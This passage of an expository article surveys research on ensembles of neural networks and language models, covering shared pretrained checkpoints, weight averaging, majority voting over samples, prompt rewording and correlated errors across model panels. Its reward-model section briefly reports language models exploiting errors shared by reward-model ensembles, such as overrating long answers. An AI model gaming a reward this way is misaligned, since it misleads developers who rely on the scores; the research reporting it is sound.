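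The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds on a road network:

| Method | Log loss | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant forecast, but its log loss was much worse because it was so overconfident. Its members were all overconfident in the same way, so averaging could not correct the error. Ensemble members also did not disagree more on shifted data. On two data sets whose training and test nodes came from differently connected parts of the graph, predictions became much less accurate, but the ensemble's gain in probability stayed below 3%.

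The members had different weights but made nearly the same predictions, whereas separately trained image networks differ in both. Averaging the weights of several members generally produced a network that performed worse than a single member.

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way these networks smooth predictions across the graph. Define the roughness of a set of predictions as the sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs of neighbouring nodes. Suppose every member fits the training labels exactly. The argument then has three steps:

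1. The members' average roughness equals the roughness of their mean prediction plus the average roughness of their deviations from it.
2. The mean prediction also fits the labels, so its roughness is at least the minimum needed to fit them. What is left over limits the roughness of the deviations.
3. The deviations are zero at the training nodes. If they also change little between neighbours, they can't become large anywhere that is well connected to a training node.

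This gives

total disagreement ≤ (average roughness − minimum roughness) / λ

where λ is large when all nodes are well connected to training nodes. Take three nodes in a row, with training labels 0 and 1 at the ends. The smoothest fit puts 0.5 in the middle and has a roughness of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Here λ is 2, so if the members' average roughness is 0.52, the variance of their predictions for the middle node is at most 0.01.

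The theorem covers predictions for nodes and assumes smoothness, which training does not guarantee. It fits the one regression data set with an unusually large gain, a network of web pages in which neighbours often have different values. Predictions there have to change between neighbours, which leaves ensemble members more room to disagree. The theorem does not explain why the Bayesian version did so much better on the road network. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian version spreads its predictions by varying the weights around one solution, while the separately trained networks arrive at nearly the same predictions.

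## Ensembles that share a pretrained model, from 2020

The members of a deep ensemble usually start from different random weights. Most people who adapt a large network today instead start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general data set. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on data for their own task. Pretraining usually takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so people can save compute by fine-tuning one saved set of pretrained weights, called a checkpoint, five separate times to get five members. The members then share most of their training, and any mistake in the checkpoint can affect all of them.

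### Why fine-tuned copies stay alike

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pairs of networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet checkpoint with pairs trained from random weights. The tasks included chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches. Two fine-tuned networks made similar mistakes, and they disagreed about fewer images than a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch did. Their weights were also closer than those of two networks trained from scratch. On clip art the distance was 178 compared with 822, though on the X-rays the difference was much smaller (200 compared with 255).

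To find out whether two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, one can test the networks on the straight line between their weights w₁ and w₂:

w(λ) = (1 − λ)·w₁ + λ·w₂, with λ running from 0 to 1

Two networks have no barrier between them if the networks along the straight line connecting their weights perform about as well as those at its ends. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between fine-tuned networks, and some points on the line performed slightly better than both ends. They did find a barrier between networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights.

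Two networks that start from identical weights can still end up in different regions of the loss landscape, because small differences early in training, such as the order of the examples, can separate them. Runs that share enough early training can end in the same region, and a finished checkpoint is well past that stage. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that a model enters its final basin at some point during pretraining and stays there during fine-tuning.

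Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much worse this makes an ensemble. They pretrained five ResNet-50 networks separately on ImageNet, once with labels and once with a method that needs none. They then built ensembles of five networks by fine-tuning either one checkpoint five times or each of the five checkpoints once. SUN-397 is a collection of photographs of scenes.

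| Accuracy of five members (%) | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | One checkpoint, star method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labels | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-100, labels | 85.7 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| SUN-397, labels | 62.2 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-10, no labels | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100, no labels | 87.3 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| SUN-397, no labels | 65.8 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

Starting each member from a separate pretrained checkpoint helped in every case, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to push members that shared a single checkpoint further apart, using snapshots from one long training run. Some extra distance helped, but networks that left the basin did worse on new images, even though they fitted their training data perfectly, because they had lost part of what they learned in pretraining.

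In the compromise shown in the right-hand column, they fine-tuned one network in the usual way and then trained the other four from it separately, so that all stayed near the checkpoint. On CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, this closed between 39% and 81% of the gap to ensembles built from separate checkpoints. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, these ensembles were less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned ones, so some of the gain applies only to familiar data.

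### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Closeness has one practical advantage. Let w̄ be the average of the members' weights. If the members lie close enough together, a network's output f changes almost linearly between them:

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + (slope of f at w̄)·(wᵢ − w̄)

The last term averages to zero over the members, so the average of their outputs is approximately f(w̄), the output of a single network with averaged weights. Running that network takes no more compute than running one member.

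Averaging weights fails for networks that have learned the same function in different ways. Take a network with two ReLU units whose incoming weights are 1 and −1 and whose outgoing weights are also 1 and −1. It returns its input. Swapping the two units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, and the network still returns its input. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

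Wortsman and colleagues (2022) popularized weight averaging for fine-tuned networks and called the result a model soup. They fine-tuned one checkpoint several times with different settings, such as learning rates, and averaged the weights. Averaging every network can work poorly, since some may lie too far from the others, so their "greedy" version keeps a network only if adding it improves the average's accuracy on held-out data. According to Sadrtdinov and colleagues, soups are usually slightly less accurate than the corresponding ensembles on familiar data but more robust under distribution shift.

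Even when there is no loss barrier between networks, averaging their weights into a soup may not help. In Sadrtdinov and colleagues' main experiments, a soup of ordinarily fine-tuned networks was no better than one network. A soup of networks trained with the star method was much better. It was as accurate as the ensemble of the same networks on CIFAR-100 and clearly more accurate than that ensemble on damaged images.

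Kim and colleagues saw both outcomes with language models. Averaging the weights of four separately pretrained models gave a score of 34.7% on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing scores about 33%. An ensemble of four 300-million-parameter models scored 62.5%. They also trained eight copies of one checkpoint, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, further on the same four billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text. A single copy answered 35.8% of test problems correctly, the ensemble of eight answered 40.6%, and a single network made by averaging the eight copies' weights answered 41.3%. Copies of one checkpoint can still differ enough that combining them adds almost five points, and here the averaged network captured all of that gain.

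### Reward models

Errors shared by an ensemble's members matter most when another model is optimised against the ensemble's scores. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgements to score answers. This training can lead the language model to answers that the reward model overrates. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers.

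Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model ensemble in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). The members of one kind had different pretraining seeds (the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data), while the members of the other differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best. The paper also found that reward models with about equal accuracy on familiar answers could score a trained language model's answers very differently, because training had moved those answers away from the reward models' own data.

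Even pretraining the reward models separately did not stop the language model from exploiting them, because some errors occurred in every member of the ensemble. For example, if five reward models all overrate long answers because they learned from judges who slightly preferred them, neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest score removes the preference. The members also agree about these answers, so measuring their disagreement does not reveal the error.

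### Many small language models or one large one

Ideally, every member of an ensemble of language models would be pretrained separately. Kim and colleagues studied such ensembles, assuming that text is scarce and computation unlimited. They trained their models many times over on the same 200 million tokens of web text.

With the usual settings, larger models and more repetition eventually made the loss on new text worse. Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual amount, solved this problem. The loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters N, in billions:

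loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the limit, so making it larger can hardly help. Kim and colleagues then kept each model at 300 million parameters and added more models to the ensemble. The ensemble's distance from its own limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K for K members, as in the variance formula.

| What grows without limit | Estimated loss limit |
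|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300M-parameter members | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Number of members and the size of each | 3.17 |

Three members were enough to beat the limit for single models. The improvement from 3.34 to 3.27 came from training each member with twice as many passes through the data and half the weight decay. These settings overfit the members and make each one worse alone, but in a large ensemble the differences between members more than make up for this. The BigChaos team had found the same thing on the Netflix data.

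The size of the members still matters, since even an infinite ensemble of 150-million-parameter models would have a loss higher than 3.43. Training the members jointly removed most of the benefit of ensembling, as it had for Allen-Zhu and Li's image networks. Ten jointly trained models had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single model's.

The limits are extrapolated from four model sizes and at most eight members, and Kim and colleagues advise treating them as rough. Repeating the single-model estimate with other seeds moved it by at most 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.09 gap between 3.43 and 3.34. The distilled student's loss does not depend on the extrapolation. The best single 300M model had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight had 3.32. A 300M student trained on real text mixed with text generated by the members reached 3.36. The student thus keeps the 83% of the gain mentioned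 earlier and beats the estimated limit for single models of any size.

### The errors that disagreement misses

An ensemble can lower the loss and still give little idea of how much error remains. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how both quantities change as models grow. Let E be the log loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Then

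average member's loss − E = disagreement + (ensemble's loss − E)

Disagreement here means the amount by which combining the members lowers the log loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine them with the normalized geometric mean. For two members that give the next token y the probabilities q₁(y) and q₂(y), this gives

disagreement = −ln [sum over y of √(q₁(y)·q₂(y))]

If two tokens are possible and two members give them probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the disagreement is −ln(0.671 + 0.224) ≈ 0.11. The combined prediction is (0.75, 0.25), and its log loss is 0.11 lower than the members' average log loss, whichever token comes next.

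The other term on the right contains the errors that the members share. Suppose the context fully determines the next token, but both members give it only 50%. Each has a loss of 0.69, and their disagreement is zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this part of the error invisible and the disagreement visible. They treat the two together as the models' epistemic uncertainty, which is correct on average only if the models are calibrated. A simple recalibration lowered the log loss of each of the 45 public models they tested by less than 0.34%.

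Their data cover 72 comparisons between public models, plus small models of their own that process text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, most of the members compared differ only in their random seeds. The Qwen pairs combine models of similar size from two generations, so their data and training methods differ too. They tested the public models on web pages collected in August 2026 to limit the chance that a model had been trained on the test text.

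In every family, both parts of the error shrank roughly as a power of the number of parameters, N. A larger exponent means the error shrinks faster.

| Family | Exponent for disagreement | Exponent for shared error | Visible share projected at 10¹² parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% |
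| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Byte-level models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% |

With ten times as many parameters, disagreement falls by 17% to 37% and the shared error by 32% to 53%. Kirsch had already shown that disagreement shrinks as networks grow. The new finding is that the shared error shrinks faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the members' error. That share is still small, and even at a trillion parameters, far more than the models in these comparisons have, at least two thirds of the error is projected not to show up as disagreement.

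Whether the visible share grows with model size depends on E, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put it between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The upper end is the lowest loss of any model they tested. If E were zero, the visible share would shrink with size in all four families of public models. The exponents for disagreement are calculated without E.

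Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement shows where a model is wrong. They used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict how far the smaller models' predictions were from it in each context. For the largest models tested in the four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this distance, while the entropy of one model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. For the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. Disagreement can therefore be useful for ranking contexts by error, even though it greatly understates the total error.

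### Sharing part of the training

Separate pretraining is expensive, and a cheaper plan is to train one model part of the way and then let several copies continue with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with byte-level models of up to 170 million parameters. They split the runs at four different points and compared the final disagreement with that of fully separate runs. If f is the fraction of training that the copies share,

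share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857·f^0.445

| Shared fraction of training | Disagreement lost | Training saved for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Two models that share the first half of their training take a quarter less training in total than two trained separately, but they lose nearly two thirds of the disagreement. The last row is an extrapolation, because the latest split tested came after 62.5% of training. The formula also can't hold all the way to f = 1, where the copies are identical and never disagree. Each model size had only one parent run and one fully separate run for comparison, and it is unknown whether the same curve applies to models a thousand times larger.

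Fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model splits them very late in training and then trains them on a different kind of data. The formula does not cover that change of data, but the direction it predicts agrees with the image experiments and with Eisenstein and colleagues' results on reward models.

Training can also reward the copies for disagreeing. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave a late copy such a reward, disagreement rose to 2.3 to 2.7 times its former level. But the members' average loss also rose, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit. As in Wood and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments, disagreement that comes from worse members is of little use.

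### Equal budgets

Suppose someone can afford either two models with N parameters each or one with 2N, trained on the same text. The pair is better if its disagreement exceeds the improvement that the larger model would bring. Write c·N^(−γ) for the disagreement of a very large ensemble, of which a pair gets about half, and a·N^(−α) for the part of a single model's loss that depends on size. The pair then wins if

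½·c·N^(−γ) > a·(1 − 2^(−α))·N^(−α)

Because α is larger than γ in the fitted curves, the right-hand side shrinks faster, so the pair must outperform the single model once N is large enough. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove this for any number of members, provided that both power laws continue to hold. They also cover the case where the single model has fewer than 2N parameters but is trained on more text, for the same total training compute. The crossing point then comes at a larger N.

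At the sizes tested, most ensembles did worse than the larger model. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, but the predicted crossing points are very uncertain. For Pythia models trained on the same text, the estimate lies between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. The range is wide because solving for N raises a ratio of fitted constants to the power 1/(α − γ). If α − γ is 0.1, a 10% increase in that ratio multiplies the crossing point by 2.6.

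For one pair of DataDecide models, the comparison with a single larger model depends on what one holds fixed. The two models had 371 million parameters each and together had a loss of 0.559 nats per byte. A single model with 759 million parameters, trained on the same amount of text, had a loss of 0.565. A model with 598 million parameters, trained on more text with nearly the same computation as the pair, matched the pair's loss. None of these models was trained for this comparison, so a difference this small proves little.

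Disagreement was higher on chess games, chemical formulas, sheet music in text form and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times as high. Many ensembles also beat a single model with the same budget on this material. This fits the general pattern that ensembles help more on unfamiliar data, though some of the models compared had also been trained on different kinds of text.

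These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, whose ensembles won easily. The main difference is how much text the models had per parameter. Kim and colleagues' 300M models had less than one token of distinct text per parameter and were trained on it at least 16 times. With so little text, a larger model soon runs out of new information, while separately trained members can still learn different parts of the text. The Pythia models had at least 25 tokens per parameter, so extra parameters still helped a lot. Developers therefore have good reason to consider an ensemble when text is scarce, but training the larger model first is probably better when computation is the limit.

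Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present their crossing point as evidence against Abe and colleagues' view that one larger network can match an ensemble. I think their measurements support that view at present sizes, and only their extrapolation counts against it.

### LoRA ensembles

Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model five times requires storing five large models. A LoRA adapter avoids this. The pretrained weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices B and A, whose product is added to it:

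new weights = W + B·A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. An ensemble of adapters therefore needs only slightly more storage than one model. But all members share W, and each can change the network only in a few directions.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their byte-level models after 62.5% of training and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining text. The adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs of full copies that split at the same point, and 9% to 18% as much as fully separate models. Raising the adapters' rank improved the individual members but did not reliably restore the disagreement. Two adapters combined also predicted worse than one full copy whose weights had all continued to learn.

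The experiment is a hard test for adapters because they had to replace more than a third of pretraining, whereas people normally use them for a narrower task after pretraining has finished. The adapters also started with a fresh optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, while the full copies kept theirs, so low rank may not explain the whole difference.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) found favourable disagreement and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. The comparison was with other fine-tuned members that share a pretrained network, not with members pretrained separately. An ensemble of adapters can clearly improve on one adapter and still miss most of what separate pretraining would reveal.

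Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, run several adapters in parallel in one small model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A learned weighting combines the adapters' internal signals before the model predicts the next token. During training, a penalty discourages the adapters from producing correlated signals. They report that the method reduced hallucinations (statements that are false or unsupported by the given text) by 14.6% on average and by up to 25.6%.

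The largest figure is the relative rise in a test score on the HaluEval benchmark, from 0.400 to 0.502. The share of wrong answers fell by about one sixth, from 60% to 50%. In its usual form, HaluEval asks a yes-or-no question about whether a text contains a hallucination, so random guessing would also score about 0.5, which casts some doubt on this gain. The gains on two other benchmarks were smaller but less open to this doubt. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, two adapters scored 0.442, compared with 0.403 for a single adapter with as many trainable weights.

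Chakrabarti and Balachundhar's theory uses the variance formula from the first section and assumes that the correlation between adapters rises as more are added. Under this assumption, there is a best number of adapters, beyond which errors increase. In their tests it was two, four or eight, depending on the benchmark. But on three of four tests of factual knowledge the best number was one, and on the fourth the gain was too small to be significant. They therefore limit their claim to errors that come from correlated internal signals. Combining adapters does not supply a fact that the shared model never learned, because every adapter lacks it.

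## Repeated samples, rephrased prompts and panels of language models

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, so they build ensembles from answers instead. They ask the same question several times, ask it in different words, or put it to several models. Each practice resembles an older method and averages over a different source of variation.

| Practice | Closest older method | What varies | What stays fixed |
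|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Monte Carlo dropout | Random choices while the model writes | Weights and prompt |
| Rephrased prompts | Test-time augmentation | Wording of the question | Weights |
| Panel of models | Blends of different models, as in the Netflix Prize | Weights, design, part of the training data | The question, and any training text the models share |

### Voting over repeated samples

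A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from the probabilities it has calculated. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore follow different reasoning and reach different results. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which has the model reason through a question several times and keeps the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 sampled answers raised the accuracy of the model PaLM-540B on school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

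When the weights and the prompt are fixed, each possible answer has a fixed probability, and the samples are independent draws. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote then converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. Breiman's order-correctness applies here too, with samples in place of training sets.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and spreads the remaining 25% over many other answers. The table shows how often a vote is right, with ties split evenly, both in this case and when the two leading answers swap probabilities.

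| Samples | Right answer 40%, leading wrong answer 35% | Right answer 35%, leading wrong answer 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | 57% | 43% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

In the right-hand column, accuracy rises before it falls. Ten samples are enough to eliminate the scattered answers, which helps the two most common answers, but too few to show reliably which of those two is more common. A trial with ten samples can therefore make voting look helpful on a question where voting over a thousand samples would fail.

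The number of samples needed depends on the gap g between the probabilities of the two leading answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof that with K samples and m possible answers, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)·exp(−K·g²/2)

When there are two possible answers and their probabilities differ by 30 percentage points, about 100 samples guarantee at least a 99% chance that the majority vote picks the model's more likely answer. With a difference of 5 points, the same guarantee takes about 3,700 samples.

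### Where the gains level off

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% accuracy by about 64 samples and hardly improved after that, although at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems.

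The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. So on more than half of the problems that the vote got right, most samples were wrong but gave different wrong answers.

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) estimated the limit of the vote for 11 reasoning models from at least 80 samples per problem. AIME is an American school mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

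| One sample → limit of the vote (%) | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 → 90.0 | 64.2 → 72.2 | 92.8 → 96.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 → 83.3 | 65.8 → 72.7 | 87.8 → 94.4 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 → 80.0 | 67.0 → 70.7 | 94.7 → 95.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 → 90.0 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 95.4 → 96.0 |

The AIME set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even so, the gains from voting differ a lot between models with similar single-sample accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1-32B start almost level on AIME, but voting adds 16 points for one and 5 for the other. The gain depends on how often the right answer is the model's most common answer without appearing in every sample.

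Most of the samples in a large vote are unnecessary. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling answers to a question once the evidence for the leading answer is strong enough. With this rule, GPT-OSS-20B did as well on MATH-500 with an average of three samples per question as with a fixed ten, and as well with an average of about ten as with a fixed hundred.

Voting can correct fewer errors when a model is already accurate. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved up to about ten samples and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo takes the decline as evidence that extra samples add noise, but it could also be explained by the small size of Flash-Lite's test, which had 250 questions, or by the use of a second model to choose the most consistent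 answer instead of counting votes.

Voting over repeated samples can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models without extended reasoning. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions.

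The two results are consistent because the losses from voting are smaller than the gains. If the right answer has a probability of 20% and another answer is more likely, a vote over many samples is 20 points less accurate than a single sample. If the right answer is the most likely one at 45%, the vote is 55 points more accurate.

### Agreement among samples

In Bahuguna's experiment, strong agreement among samples was an unreliable sign that the answer was right. The leading answer was right on only 52.5% of the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, and on 28.6% of those where Llama's did. A rule that stopped after eight samples if they agreed strongly, and otherwise took all 64, used about a third fewer samples but did not improve accuracy.

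Language models' errors are more alike when they reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, each with and without first writing out its reasoning. For every question, Althoubi took eight samples and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. For example, if six samples are wrong, with four giving one answer and two giving another, that chance is (4·3 + 2·1)/(6·5) ≈ 0.47.

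Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger model it went from 30% to 49% on MATH-500 and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond. When errors are concentrated, right answers that are in the minority are less likely to win the vote. But reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

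Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

### Averaging over rewordings

Repeated sampling cannot show how much an answer depends on the wording of the prompt. Suppose a user could ask a question in three equally good ways:

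| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60% | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| Leading wrong answer | 30% | 35% | 60% | 42% |

Using only wording C gives the wrong answer, and more samples make that result more certain. A vote over equally many samples from each wording eventually gives the right answer, but its lead is so small that this takes thousands of samples. Wording A alone would need far fewer. As with altered images, averaging protects against an unlucky choice but does not necessarily beat the best one.

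The formula that splits the variance of dropout passes also applies here, with wordings in place of passes. In the example, the total variance of 0.246 consists of 0.217 from random sampling and 0.029 from the wording. If one draws J wordings at random from a large pool with these averages and takes K samples from each, the share of right answers has variance

0.217/(J·K) + 0.029/J

The variance is 0.036 (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points) with 30 samples from one wording, and 0.008 (9 points) with one sample from each of 30 wordings. For the same number of calls, new wordings are therefore more useful than new samples of the same wording, as long as all the wordings mean the same thing.

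Averaging across wordings has a similar effect on confidence. If a model gives the same answer 95% of the time under one wording and 55% under another, the average of 75% summarizes its confidence better than either figure. Answers that change with the wording are a reason for caution, but consistent answers are only weak evidence of truth, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it under every wording.

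Rewording a prompt can also change the question. If sales fell by exactly 10%, "Did sales fall by at least 10%?" and "Did sales fall by more than 10%?" have different correct answers, so averaging the responses makes no sense. Test-time augmentation fails in the same way when altering an image changes its correct label.

Changing a question's format can make it harder even when the scientific content stays the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond questions and asked models to answer freely. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Without the options, the models could no longer compare answers or guess among four. Averaging across the two formats would mix an easier task with a harder one.

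Reordering a question's options can change a model's answers even though the meaning stays the same. Althoubi cites a 2026 experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%, so part of the samples' agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. Students ran the models for a course and did not record the exact versions, so the figures are less precise than they look.

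If one translates the answer letters back into the options they stand for and averages over all 24 orders of four options, the result cannot depend on the original order. This is because the 24 reorderings form a group, just as leaving an image unchanged and mirroring it do.

*Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) varied another part of the prompt, the worked example. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the star ratings, from one to five, of 1,000 restaurant reviews. Niimi used five prompts, each with a different review and its rating as the example, and took the median of the five predictions. The examples were either chosen at random or typical of five clusters of similar reviews. The table gives the root-mean-square error in stars. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are.

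| Examples, temperature | Average prompt | Best prompt | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.8 | 0.629 | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| Random, 1.5 | 0.880 | 0.628 | 0.572 |
| Typical, 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.568 | 0.593 |
| Typical, 1.5 | 0.887 | 0.539 | 0.512 |

The median beat the average prompt every time, but it beat the best prompt only at the higher temperature. With typical examples at that temperature, one prompt had an error of 1.95 stars, but it had little effect on the median. Each prompt had its own random seed, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the example from the effect of random sampling. A median over repeated samples from one prompt would have shown how much the examples added.

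### Models that make the same mistakes

Combining answers from different models can remove errors specific to one model's weights, but it removes less when the models' errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured error correlations for 15 models that estimated unknown quantities to the nearest power of ten. The deviations of repeated samples from a model's own average estimate for a question were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). The average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme questions.

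Repeated sampling therefore removed the scatter around each model's average but not the error in that average, most of which the other models shared. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear wrong on the same questions, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%.

Studies from 2025 had found the same on a larger scale. Chen reports that Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found substantially correlated errors, with higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same provider. Bay and Yearick cite a study by Kohli in which the errors of nine models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones.

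*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Correlated errors may not be the only reason the vote lost. When models differ in accuracy, an unweighted vote can do worse than the best of them even if their errors are independent. For example, if three models with independent errors are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. If each were instead right about 77% of the time, which is the same average accuracy, their majority would be right 86% of the time, nine points better than any of them alone.

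When a panel includes many models from one family, they can make the same errors and outvote a better model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, including five from the Qwen2.5-VL family. The vote scored 86.70%, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, partly because models in the same family shared errors.

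### A ceiling from shared failures

If every model in a panel gets a question wrong, no method that chooses among their answers, including voting, can get it right. The accuracy of any such method is therefore at most 1 − β, where β is Chen's symbol for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The limit doesn't apply to a system that reads the answers and writes a new one.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β. The table shows two panels of three models on four questions, where R means right and W means wrong.

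| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | β | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | WWR | WRW | RWW | RRR | 0 | 25% |
| Panel 2 | WWW | WRR | RWR | RRW | 25% | 75% |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two questions and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, so all pairwise correlations are zero. Yet β differs between the panels, and the one with the higher ceiling has a much less accurate vote. When β is low, at least one model usually has the right answer, but the vote can still be wrong.

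Chen measured β for up to 67 models from 21 providers, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| | MATH-500 | Programming contests | GPQA Diamond, with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models / questions | 67 / 330 | 18 / 63 | 52 / 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| All models wrong (β) | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted a β of 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4), an estimate based on just 17 questions. Chen also found that using the simple correlation between right-or-wrong scores, which is easier to calculate, would have made the discrepancy look like a factor of 32.

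Every GPQA Diamond question was answered correctly by at least one model, but this reveals little about what the models know. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million. When 79 questions were asked without the options, there were 10 that every model missed.

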